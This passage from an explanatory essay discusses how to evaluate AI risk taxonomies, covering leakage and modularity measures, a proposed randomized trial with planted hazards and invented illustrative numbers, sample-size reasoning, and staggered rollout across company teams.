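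The generated taxonomies had other faults that checking one category at a time would not reveal. At least 97.7% of their lowest-level names repeated the full name of a category above them, compared with 13.9% and 2.9% in the taxonomies in use. In one generated taxonomy, all 158 second-level categories had exactly one subcategory, so one level of the tree added no distinctions.

Chellingi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the existing taxonomies is somewhat unfair, because the company's system built those taxonomies using checks similar to the new measures. The comparison between the two generated taxonomies for the smaller set is fairer, because the same agent produced both from the same material. Their leakage still differed by 27 percentage points.

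Low leakage doesn't show that a taxonomy is useful. A taxonomy with a single top-level category would have no leakage, but its modularity would be zero, which is one reason to report modularity as well. The results also depend on how each record was classified, and some customers complain about two unrelated things at once. Most importantly, nobody measured whether teams solved problems faster with one taxonomy than with another. The study shows that taxonomies that look equally good can differ greatly in a property that teams probably need, and Chellingi and colleagues don't claim more than that.

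### Designing a fair trial

A trial of an AI risk taxonomy could use a realistic description of an AI system, such as an assistant that reads a hospital's email and books appointments. The researchers plant hazards in the design and ask analysts to find them. The trial could run as follows:

1. Assign analysts at random to the taxonomy, a rival taxonomy or no taxonomy. The last group gets equally long general advice, so that all three have something to read.
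2. Plant some hazards that both taxonomies list and others that neither does. People who designed neither taxonomy should choose them.
3. Give everyone the same time, and record when they finish.
4. Remove category names from the answers, because these would reveal which group an analyst was in.
5. Have scorers who don't know the groups count the planted hazards found, the false alarms, and any real hazards that the researchers had not planted.

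The unlisted hazards matter because a taxonomy can raise the total while making people worse at finding whatever it omits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 planted hazards:

| Group | Average found of 12 listed hazards | Average found of 8 unlisted hazards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxonomy | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Taxonomy | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Rival taxonomy | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Without the rival in the trial, the taxonomy would have appeared to help, since it raised the total from 8 to 10. With only listed hazards, the two taxonomies would have appeared equal. The full trial shows that the rival is better, because it helps as much with listed hazards without narrowing attention to them.

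If no rival were available, the decision to use the taxonomy would depend on how common unlisted hazards are in real systems. In this example, the taxonomy raises the chance of finding a listed hazard by 33 percentage points and lowers the chance of finding an unlisted one by 25 points. It therefore helps on average if fewer than about 57% of real hazards are unlisted, assuming all hazards are equally serious. If unlisted hazards are more serious, the limit is lower.

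Such a trial need not be very large. If analysts' hazard totals have a standard deviation of about three, 36 analysts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two between the group averages. Using several systems would be wise, though, because a taxonomy that suits a hospital assistant may not suit a trading agent.

### When the real outcome is too slow or rare

People use risk taxonomies to prevent harm, which a test with planted hazards does not directly measure. But serious harm may be too rare or too slow to measure. Suppose that 1% of AI deployments cause a serious incident each year and that a very good taxonomy would halve this rate. A trial would need about 4,700 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. No such trial is possible for a catastrophe that has never happened.

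The objection is correct about prevented harm, but it doesn't justify going back to asking experts whether they find the taxonomy useful. To prevent harm, someone must first notice the hazard, report it clearly, persuade the developers to act, and fix it without creating another. Researchers can measure each of these steps within days or months. A taxonomy that doesn't help people notice hazards or deal with them is unlikely to prevent much harm.

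Success at an early step is weaker evidence, because early measures can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart-attack patients because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign. When researchers ran a large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. Similarly, a taxonomy might help analysts find many small hazards but leave developers too busy to fix a serious one. Trials of taxonomies should therefore weight hazards by severity and follow some of them through to repair.

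Companies could collect better evidence by introducing a taxonomy to some teams before others. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft used their 2019 list to change its development process across the whole organisation, which left no teams for comparison. A company could instead introduce a new taxonomy to a randomly chosen half of its product teams in January and to the rest in July, then compare the flaws that outsiders found in each group's products. Some teams would get the taxonomy six months later, but that delay is easy to justify if nobody yet knows whether the taxonomy helps.
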